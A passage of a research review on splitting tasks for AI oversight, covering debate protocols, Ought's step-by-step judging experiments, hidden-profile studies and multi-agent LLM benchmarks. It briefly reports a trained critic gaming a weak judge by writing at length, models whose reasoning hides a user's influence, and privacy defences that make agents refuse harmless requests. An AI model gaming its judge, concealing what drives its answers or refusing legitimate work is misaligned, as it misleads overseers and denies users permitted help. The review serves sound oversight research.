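- If the only honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, but it means that a correct argument with 1,000 indispensable steps still can't win.
- The size of Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), because he has to consider every combination of answers to q subclaims. That is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.
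- The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method of constructing one requires knowing the true answers. In practice, training would have to find it.

The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, which came from the definition of stability. A July 2026 revision corrected it.

Li and colleagues improve on these results with a simpler protocol. Alice gives her subclaims and an answer to each. Bob can object that her division is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for the ones that matter more. If Alice's main answer is wrong, each run of d rounds has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching her. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 runs would catch her 99% of the time, even if each claim has 99 subclaims and the full argument has 970,299 final steps. If all the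 subclaims had to be true, ρ would be 99 and the chance of catching her in one run could be as low as 1 in 970,299.

They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Hidden errors in fragile arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to find, even with better debate rules.

### Whether the guarantees cover missing interactions

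These guarantees don't extend to missing interactions. In their proof, Li and colleagues argue that if Alice's main answer is wrong, at least one of her sub-answers must be wrong, because otherwise the combining rule would have given the right answer. Bob therefore has an error to find. But in the case for cancelling the cheap tool, the recommendation is bad even though all the sub-answers are right. The human will confirm any sub-answer Bob picks, so Alice wins every run.

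In prover-estimator debate, Bob can lose when his estimate is right. Suppose he knows about the invoicing system and gives "cancel the tool" a probability of 10%. Alice says this is too low and offers her three true subclaims. If Bob honestly rates all three as certain, the combining rule returns "cancel", and Alice collects a reward for exposing his low estimate. If he rates them as doubtful, the human judge will find that they are true.

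Stability doesn't help either, because it concerns errors in the subclaims Alice lists. Suppose the question is whether a particular patient should take the drug, and Alice relies on the large majority of studies in its favour. Her argument holds even if many of those studies contain errors, but it fails if the drug reacts badly with another medicine the patient takes and none of the studies covers the combination.

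Li and colleagues address this within their theory by letting the combining rule reject a division and requiring that a human can easily verify any division it accepts. Someone who knows that tools can depend on each other would reject Alice's three subclaims as incomplete. But the person who approves the division then has to notice the gap before the debate starts. That is easy in the prime example, because two halves of a range plainly cover the whole range, but much harder for a company's software or a patient's treatment.

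The original form of debate is better suited to catching missing interactions, because either side can bring up a new fact. In the vacation example, Alice's objection to Bali points out an interaction between the destination and the date the passport arrives. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar case in ordinary debate, where a reviewer of a program points out that the production system runs a different version of a library from the one in the documentation. In their own protocol, Bob can only assign probabilities. They list the lack of arguments and counterarguments among the protocol's shortcomings, and it seems the most serious one for catching missing interactions.

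### Experiments with debate

An opponent who can speak freely helps only if it knows the missing fact and can show the judge why it matters. There is some evidence that opponents do this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which judges heard either a debate or a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser, and with human advisers many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. This is similar to missing an interaction between parts, except that when a task is divided, the evidence may not be known to anyone in the debate.

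How well debate works also depends on the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that debate led people to correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to weak judges, at least for grading a stronger model's answers during training. It also cites earlier work comparing four oversight games, including debate. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

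Training a useful critic is harder than the theory might suggest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models trained on mathematics with rewards from a weaker AI judge. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. In preliminary runs without limits on its turn, the critic won by writing at length, which the judge tended to favour. A critic that knows about the invoicing system would face the same difficulty, because it has to persuade a judge who has just confirmed that every claim in the case for cancelling the tool is true.

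## Experiments with people who each see one part

Proposals for supervising AI step by step depend on a person's ability to judge one step without seeing the rest. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested this with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a claim tree, with the claim at the top, a few subclaims below it, and short quotes from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert read the same review and added rebuttal quotes to undermine each step.

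The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely that subclaim was. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

A tree with both subclaims and quotes has depth 2. At depth 1, quotes support the main claim directly, and at depth 0 the judges see only the claim. The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. At depth 2 the trees had 207 steps in total, about four each, and at least four people judged each step.

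### How much the settings mattered

The judges often disagreed about the same step, so Ought needed a rule for combining their estimates. A step passed if the estimate at a chosen percentile exceeded a chosen threshold. The 50th percentile is the middle estimate, and the 1st is close to the lowest.

After seeing the data, Ought looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the process accepts. At depth 2, the best settings accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true. Other settings did much worse:

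| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The two settings with high precision let a single doubtful judge veto a whole argument, and they rejected more than half of the true claims.

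Precision of 0.91 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the same search found a setting with perfect precision at depth 0, where the judges had no evidence and were guessing. That setting accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true. Luck is a poorer explanation at depth 2, where 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true. Picking 11 of the 49 claims at random would yield at least 10 true ones less than once in 500 tries. But the search tried many settings, so a lucky result was more likely than that.

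A simpler count also suggests that the judges could find some bad steps. When each step is scored by the 25th percentile of its estimates, nine of the 25 false claims have a step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims. The other 16 false claims have no step scored that low.

We can't tell from these results whether more division helps or hurts. Depth 1 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, and it differed from depth 2 by one true claim and one false claim. No group of ordinary judges saw the whole tree or read the whole review, so we also can't separate the errors caused by division from those the same people would have made anyway.

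### Claims that passed because something was missing

Ought examined the mistakes at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the process had accepted, although its precision and accuracy figures for this setting imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. Seven of those eight also had complicated steps, so it isn't clear how much of the problem would remain if the steps were simpler.

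One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's political statements, its criticism of Chinese Communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of these shows that the political statement was what pleased the reviewer, who was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could rebut only with quotes from the review, so they had no way to point out that this evidence was missing.

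In this case, the judge of the top step saw all the subclaims and could have noticed the gap, so more careful instructions for that judge might help. Other false claims misled judges because the text that would have corrected those claims was elsewhere in the review.

For example, one claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film a "movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotes could reasonably take the activists for teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which a reader of the whole review can work out from several remarks, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate.

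Ought found this pattern in many claims and described it with two probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quote and t the whole review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The claim seems likely from the quote but very unlikely from the rest of the review. A rebuttal could contain about 200 characters. Sometimes a 300-character quote would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

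A short rebuttal fails when the context is scattered because it can't fit enough of that context. Suppose a claim starts at 60%, and the review contains five independent remarks that each divide the claim's odds by 1.7. A rebuttal with room for only one remark lowers the probability to 47%, whichever remark the expert picks, and leaves the judge undecided. All five together would lower it to just under 10%.

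The same difficulty led judges to reject true claims. Six of the 12 true claims that failed at this setting had ambiguous or indirect evidence. One review praised a film by describing a decent woman's bad week: she deals with an old racist at work, sits in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence in it shows much about the film's quality. The experts' mistakes in writing claims and choosing quotes contributed to eight of the 12 failures.

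Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, training the judges better and building larger trees, but it had not tested any of these. Larger trees could include more of the scattered context, but they would also have more steps at which someone could leave it out. The claims were not a representative sample, because Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the trees, and chose claims that suited a tree of depth 2.

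### Passing work from one person to the next

In earlier experiments, Ought had people divide the work itself. One series, called Relay, used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. Each participant worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then left the code and notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they solved four of the 40 puzzles in 281 attempts that took about 47 hours in total.

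The 36 failures can't all be blamed on the division. The average puzzle received seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 puzzles received fewer than five. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and Ought didn't report how a single person would have done in the same total time.

The participants' experience shows what can go wrong at an interface. They often worked with strangers and couldn't be sure the code they received was correct, and sometimes it had bugs. Most people also needed several attempts to learn to prepare the problem for the next person instead of making as much progress as they could. Restating the problem more simply, writing tests for its parts and keeping a list of next tasks seemed to help.

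In another series, called Mosaic, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, by dividing them into subquestions. Most contributions had a 90-second limit. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few in their one-hour sessions. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

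### Hidden profiles

The people in Ought's experiments worked under tight limits on what they could read or pass on. Since the 1980s, social psychologists have studied groups whose members can talk to each other, using a task called a hidden profile. In this task, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the facts that members hold privately.

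Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example in which three people must choose between options A and B. There are seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows all four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each therefore sees three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they share everything, they will see all seven facts for A and should choose A.

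In the experiment, groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. The other two each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups, every member read all of this. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person, so the group still had every fact between them. Stasser and Titus warned all participants that the descriptions they read might be incomplete and that others might know things they didn't.

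Of the 18 groups in which everyone had all the facts, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided among the members. Because people were assigned to groups at random and the total information was the same, the difference must come from how the facts were distributed. Ought's experiments had no comparison this well controlled.

Discussion slightly reduced support for candidate A, the right answer, in the version designed to make most members prefer candidate B. Before talking, 25% of the members preferred A and 61% preferred B. Afterwards, 20% preferred A and 75% preferred B. Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more when their members started out divided between B and C, but only 12% of those groups chose A. Seven groups with divided facts did choose A, and in each at least two members had favoured A from the start.

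Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases. People mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to one. After the discussion, the students recalled more good points about the winning candidate than before, even though most of them had already read those points.

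In a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) measured how decision quality relates to two features of a group's discussion. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* that decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of the private information the group pooled, and 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on private information. Squared, these correlations correspond to about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality. It therefore seems to matter more that the private facts come out at all than that the group spends most of its time on them. These are correlations, though, and a more careful group might both share more and decide better.

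According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, the same meta-analysis found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer but spent a greater proportion of their discussion on information everyone already had.

Conflicting goals don't explain the failures either. The experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* gave the members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but the groups still chose the worse option most of the time.

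### When the facts are shared and the answer is still wrong

Even when a discussion includes every fact, people may still choose wrongly. In two experiments by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, described in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people read their own share of the facts about job candidates, then the record of a discussion that contained all the facts. They hardly ever found the best candidate. By contrast, most of Stasser and Titus's groups succeeded when everyone had all the facts from the start. An early preference based on partial facts seems to make people discount the facts that arrive later. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged everything.

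Hearing other people's preferences makes the task harder still. In one study that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of participants solved the task when they didn't know the others' preferences, and 28% solved it when they knew them, even if one of those preferences was for the right option. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when members exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% when they exchanged preferences first. This adds to the case for asking workers for facts instead of verdicts, because hearing verdicts first made people worse at using the facts available to them.

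Researchers have tried several other remedies. Nicholson and colleagues report that groups shared more information and made better decisions when they knew which member had which information, or when they had to rank all the options. Assigning each member one candidate to argue for led members to share more of the facts that only they had, but didn't improve the decision. Making groups answerable to an outside audience improved neither sharing nor decisions.

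In a hiring task, Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their decision had turned out badly and to list the reasons. This improved the exchange of information and the decision. The exercise is similar to a tension-extraction step, except that the people looking for problems still have their private facts and can bring them up, while a main agent often has only the reports.

### Facts that have to be combined

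In most hidden-profile tasks, losing one fact rarely changes the answer, whereas in the subscription review, the link between the cheap tool and the invoicing system reverses the recommendation by itself. In the choice of a student president, each good point counts in A's favour on its own, and the group only has to add them up. Some researchers make sure that no single fact decides the answer. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) uses a task in which five people choose one of three cities for an international sporting event, and each person gets 14 or 15 of the 30 facts. The researchers asked people which facts would rule a city out. For 25 of the 30 facts, fewer than 5% said the fact would, and the highest figure for any fact was 17%.

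Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, used a task that contains real interactions. Four village leaders must decide where to send people during a flood. West City is across a bridge and has hotels with supplies. East Town is through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a school without much privacy, and everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway. Each leader has one private fact:

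- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

None of these facts rules out a destination on its own. The first two together mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the last two mean that the tunnel is blocked, so the right answer is North Hill. A leader who knows only that a truck was heading for the tunnel has little reason to mention it.

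Li, Naito and Shirado recruited 96 people online, in 24 groups of four, for this task and two others. The groups had 15 minutes to chat, and members earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group got it right. Before the discussion, 12.5% of people chose correctly. Afterwards 38.5% did, compared with 60.4% when people had all the facts from the start.

Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap. Even with all the information, only 60.4% of people chose correctly, so dividing the information doesn't explain the errors of the other 40% or so. And in a task with three options, 38.5% is only slightly better than the 33% that people would get by picking at random. Much of the discussion's benefit went into correcting errors that the shared facts had caused beforehand.

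### From constructed tasks to ordinary decisions

These failure rates apply to tasks that researchers designed to mislead. If private facts mostly support the same choice as shared ones, a group can ignore them and still choose correctly. Stasser and Titus include such a case in their small example, where each person knows three facts for A and two for B, and everyone prefers A before anyone speaks. To estimate how often divided information spoils real decisions, we would also need to know how often real decisions contain a hidden profile, which nobody has measured. If one decision in 20 did, and groups got 82% of those wrong, as the student groups did, hidden profiles would lead to a wrong choice in about 4% of all decisions.

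*Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, by Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, examined how people share facts they have found themselves rather than been given by an experimenter. In a hiring task, senior business executives searched for their own information about the candidates. Some facts ended up with everyone, some with a few people and some with one person. In discussion, as in laboratory studies, the executives mentioned facts that everyone knew more than those that only some knew, and they mentioned facts that one person knew least. The reasons seemed to differ from those in laboratory studies, so a remedy that works on students with prepared descriptions may not work as well on people who did their own research.

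## Experiments with language models that each hold part of the information

Li and colleagues asked groups of people where to send the residents of a village during a flood. They also gave that task and two others to groups of four AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When the facts were divided among the agents, 0.8% of them chose correctly before discussion and 23.3% afterwards. When every agent had all the facts from the start, 73.3% chose correctly. Among people, 38.5% chose correctly after discussing divided facts, and 60.4% did when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 was therefore better than people at drawing the right conclusion from a complete set of facts, but worse at pooling facts that were divided among the group.

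### How HiddenBench selects its tasks

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies with people, and had GPT-4.1 write the rest. They told it to write shared facts that point to a particular wrong option, and one private fact for each agent, so that the right answer could be identified only by combining all the private facts.

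GPT-4.1 produced 200 drafts. Li and colleagues tested each one with agents that couldn't talk to each other, ten times with all the facts given to every agent and ten times with the facts divided among them. They kept the 57 drafts for which at least 80% of the agents were right when they had all the facts and at most 20% were right when the facts were divided.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The filter widens this gap because it removes tasks that an agent can usually solve from its own share of the facts and tasks that are too hard even with all the facts. The 30.1% comes from tasks built to mislead, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary divided work fails.

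Scores varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano's score did not improve with discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than with all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its score with all the facts reliably predicted how well a group of its copies would do.

An intervention that helps one model can harm another. On the three original tasks, telling one of the four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

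More discussion didn't close the gap. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks was 10.8% after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues interpret the drop at 20 rounds as the agents becoming more committed to a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are wide enough that the drop could be due to chance.

They also conclude that larger groups do worse, but the evidence is thin. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four, 6 in groups of five, 20 in groups of six and less than one in groups of seven. Each group size had different tasks, and the results for groups of five, six and seven come from only five tasks each.

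Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, repeated the HiddenBench test with 12 models, some of them newer. Agents that took turns speaking averaged 26%. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had the highest score of the 12 when given all the facts, at 95.4%, but scored 43.1% after discussion when the facts were divided among agents. The gap remained after a year of progress, although neither study includes the leading models of late 2026.

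Babu and colleagues also generated tasks about planning group trips, and found the opposite on those. Agents that each had only some of the facts were right 49.8% of the time after discussion, while agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them were right 36.6% of the time. An agent can have every fact and still use them badly, so discussion may help agents both share facts and use them better.

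### Failing to share facts and failing to combine them

Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail to state their private facts or fail to use the facts that others state. They forced every agent to disclose everything it knew in its first message, then let the discussion continue. On a sample of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could evidently use the facts once someone had stated them.

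The starting scores in this test are oddly low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the whole benchmark, so the sample seems unusually hard, and the improvement would probably be smaller across all 65 tasks. But the scores after disclosure are high enough that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the exact starting scores.

Weaker interventions had less effect. When an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round, GPT-4.1 reached 24.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.3%. A summary can't add a fact that no agent has mentioned. In a separate test on the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 36.7% when the prompt warned that others might have different information, and 46.7% when it told agents to share everything. A short protocol for exchanging facts before deciding helped much more.

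In the transcripts, agents running a better model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more, while agents running weaker models agreed on East Town before anyone had mentioned the fire. Li and colleagues conclude that agents don't reason about what others might know but haven't said.

Another possible cause is the prompt, which told agents to keep each response to "just one or two sentences". An agent that has to be brief may leave out a fact that seems unimportant, as a subagent does when it writes a short summary. Forced disclosure removed both this limit and the need to decide what to share. This was easy because each agent had only a few facts, but a subagent that has read tens of thousands of tokens can't disclose everything without undoing the division of the problem.

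In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the input to each of 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents, which then exchanged messages or files. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, any agent may need data from any other. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three models, succeeded 36.9% of the time on average over all tasks, including 62% on the easiest and 12% on the hardest. It never succeeded on the hardest tasks with 50 or more agents.

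Liu and colleagues also gave the complete input to a single agent. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, groups of just two agents lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate. The task was the same, so this loss comes from dividing it.

They argue that the agents gathered enough information and then failed to combine it. Their main evidence is a score for partly correct answers, which averaged 88% on the easiest tasks, compared with a success rate of 62%. But on those tasks the score is the share of agents whose answers are close to the right one, so it doesn't show which facts each agent had when it went wrong.

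Chu and Shen separate the possible failures more cleanly by recording which facts reach the agent that gives the final answer. Their tests include all three of these:

- **The format loses the information.** In an extended version of the connector task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Passing on the product specifications gave it in all 60.
- **The sender omits something.** In the task with the manual, Gemma, a small Google model, failed to pass on which entry mattered in 32 of 50 cases.
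- **The reader misuses what it receives.** A Qwen model that received a complete manual of 1,024 entries answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when it had more room to reason.

The findings of HiddenBench and Silo-Bench can therefore both hold for their own tasks. In HiddenBench, each agent has a short fact whose meaning is clear once it is next to the others, so the difficulty is getting the agents to state their facts. In Silo-Bench, agents that have exchanged everything must still do a long calculation. The subscription review is closer to HiddenBench. A main agent that reads "the cheap tool sends orders to the invoicing system" next to a plan to cancel the tool would probably see the conflict, but it may never receive that sentence.

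### Lost facts that leave the answer unchanged

These experiments count a loss only if it changes the answer. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) also checked the record of facts that agents produced together. They took descriptions of patients and disasters from existing datasets and divided the facts among agents, for example by type of medical information. The agents had to reconstruct the full description and answer a question about it.

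Wan and colleagues report that dividing the facts lowered the quality of the record by about 34% in both of their comparisons, even when every fact was reliable. Answer accuracy fell by only 6.9% in one and 12.4% in the other. The questions come from existing datasets rather than a generator instructed to mislead, so these smaller losses in accuracy may be closer to what ordinary questions would show than the gap in HiddenBench.

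The missing facts can still matter later. Wan and colleagues also planted misleading claims in their main tests, where the agents answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but scored 43.1% on the record. When the researchers used records that still contained errors to write broader treatment plans, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on a correct record. A subscription review could likewise make the right recommendation this month but lose a dependency that the company will need to know about when it replaces its invoicing system next year.

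### Long texts divided into pieces

In HiddenBench, one agent could easily have read all the facts, so dividing them had no benefit. Xu and colleagues tested texts long enough to cause trouble for a single model. They used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens for six tasks:

- finding the value stored under a given key
- finding the *k*th largest or smallest number in a list
- summarising a book
- answering open questions about a text
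- answering multiple-choice questions about a text
- naming a character whose name someone has masked in a script

The experiments compared one model reading the whole input with workers that each read one piece and a manager that combined their reports. The table gives results for two of the models at the full length. The ranges show scores across piece sizes from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, and a perfect score is 1.

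| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, divided | Llama 3.1 70B, whole | Llama 3.1 70B, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lookup | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Finding a number | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Multiple choice | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summary | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
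| Masked character | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

Both models were better at finding a number when the list was split into pieces than the stronger GPT-4o was with the whole list, where it scored 0.33. Splitting gives each worker a shorter list to search. It loses little as long as the instructions ask each worker for enough numbers, because nothing in one piece changes the meaning of a number in another.

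In key lookup, dividing the input made little difference for GPT-4o, which scored 1.00 on the whole text. It made a large difference for the other two models, which did much better with pieces of any size than with the whole text. Xu and colleagues classify key lookup as a task where division makes little difference, because the size of the pieces hardly affected the score.

Identifying the masked character was the only task in which dividing the text never beat reading it whole. Llama's score fell from 0.17 with pieces of 64,000 tokens to 0.04 with pieces of 1,000. To work out who is speaking, a model needs to compare how characters talk to each other across many scenes, and a worker with one scene lacks the context to tell which details will matter. The task was hard even with the whole script, on which neither model reached 0.20.

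For questions and summaries, the result depended on the size of the pieces. On open questions, Llama scored 0.56 with the whole text, 0.63 with pieces of 16,000 tokens, and 0.44 with pieces of 1,000. The best figure in each range slightly overstates performance, because it comes from choosing the size after seeing the scores. Xu and colleagues found that testing each size on five documents usually led to a choice nearly as good as the best one.

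They also tried overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens, so that both would include the passage at their boundary. This hardly helped. With pieces of 16,000 tokens, Llama's summary score rose from 0.24 to 0.25 and its masked-character score stayed at 0.07, while its score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Overlap can keep a sentence at a boundary whole, but it doesn't put related passages from the first and last chapters in the same piece.

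Better instructions for the workers and the manager helped in finding numbers and answering multiple-choice questions. A separate planning model wrote these instructions, but it could also write poor ones. For a question about what people plan to wear to a graduation, it told each worker to focus on one of the four possible answers, without assigning a different answer to each worker. A worker that followed this instruction could ignore evidence for the other three answers.

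All these models date from 2024. In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Google's Gemini 2.5 models on 102 questions about sets of financial reports or academic papers. Each set had 200,000 to 250,000 tokens, and every document in it was relevant to the answer. One system gave the whole set to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other gave each document to a separate subagent, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro combine the findings.

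This time the undivided system did better, with an average score of 68.0 out of 100 compared with 58.1, though the divided one cost 62% less. Their scores were almost the same on comparison questions (42.7 and 42.2), where a subagent typically only has to report a figure from its own document. The gap was largest on questions that require a chain of reasoning across documents (60.9 and 44.1).

We would expect this pattern if interactions between documents were being lost, but the subagents also ran on a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and searched their documents for passages instead of reading them in full. The divided system still lost 12.4 points on questions that only require finding one fact, so much of the loss probably has nothing to do with interactions. The chain-of-reasoning group also had only 11 questions.

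Comparing the two studies still shows that the length at which dividing a task begins to help depends on the model. A text that was too long for GPT-4o mini to handle takes up an eighth of a one-million-token window. As models get better at reading long inputs, there is less reason to divide a task of a given size.

### What isolation does for oversight

A separate context also keeps out information that shouldn't influence the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied this with an early Claude model in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They wanted the model's written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Otherwise, someone who checks the reasoning isn't checking what produced the answer.

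One experiment compared three methods on 1,200 questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the first method, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in one context. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that didn't contain the original question, then used the answers to reach a conclusion.

| | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
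|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answer changes after an error is inserted in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The last row shows the benefit of isolation most directly. A user's remark such as "I think the answer is B" can sway a model that sees it, and the model's reasoning didn't mention that influence. If the context contains only "When did Paramore form?", the remark can't affect that part of the reasoning.

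The accuracy figures give a rough estimate of this effect. Writing subquestions lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and moving them to separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8. Some of that loss came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes failed to get an answer, then asked the same subquestion again without adding the missing context.

The middle row is more ambiguous. If an inserted error changes the answer, the model was using its reasoning, which helps anyone who wants to check that reasoning. But a genuine mistake in one context is then also more likely to reach the conclusion. The study used one model and four sets of short questions, so the size of the trade-off may be quite different for current agents.

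### Harmless answers that reveal something together

Isolation can also prevent agents from noticing that their answers are dangerous in combination. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied this with private information in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. In one of their scenarios, one agent can match customer numbers to names, a second knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. None of them holds anything very sensitive. But someone who questions all three can learn that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and has no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

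Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios with sensitive and harmless versions. In both, the agent asking the questions had to combine answers from several other agents. The combined answers revealed something private in the sensitive version but served an ordinary purpose in the harmless one, such as spotting duplicate insurance claims.

Without special defences, the questioner failed to learn the private fact in 31.1% of sensitive cases when the other agents ran on Qwen3-32B, 34.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% with GPT-5. The first two figures probably overstate how often agents recognised a danger, because the questioner failed at exactly the same rates in the harmless cases. The Qwen and Gemini agents apparently didn't distinguish between the two kinds of case, and the failures look like ordinary errors.

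The questioner also had an advantage, because Patil and colleagues gave it a correct plan for which questions to ask. The results are therefore close to the worst case and don't show how often a real attacker would succeed.

One of several defences tested told each agent to consider what the questioner might already know and could work out from another answer. This stopped 88.8% to 96.6% of the sensitive attempts, but success on harmless requests fell to between 52.9% and 61.6%. An agent that can't see what the others have revealed has to guess, and it often refuses without good reason.

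In another defence, the agents saw each other's exchanges with the questioner and then voted on each request, which any single agent could refuse. This stopped between 86.5% and 89.9% of the sensitive attempts, while the success rate on harmless requests was between 66.3% and 70.2%. Some of this protection comes from the veto alone. When a single Qwen agent voted several times and refused if any vote was negative, it stopped 97.1% of the attempts, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

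The best pairing of model and defence handled both versions of a scenario correctly only 61.8% of the time. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a 2026 survey of privacy in AI agents, describes disclosure by combination as the outcome that controls on individual steps address least. Agents can also disclose private information this way when they are working together and nobody is attacking them.

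## One agent compared with several on software and research tasks

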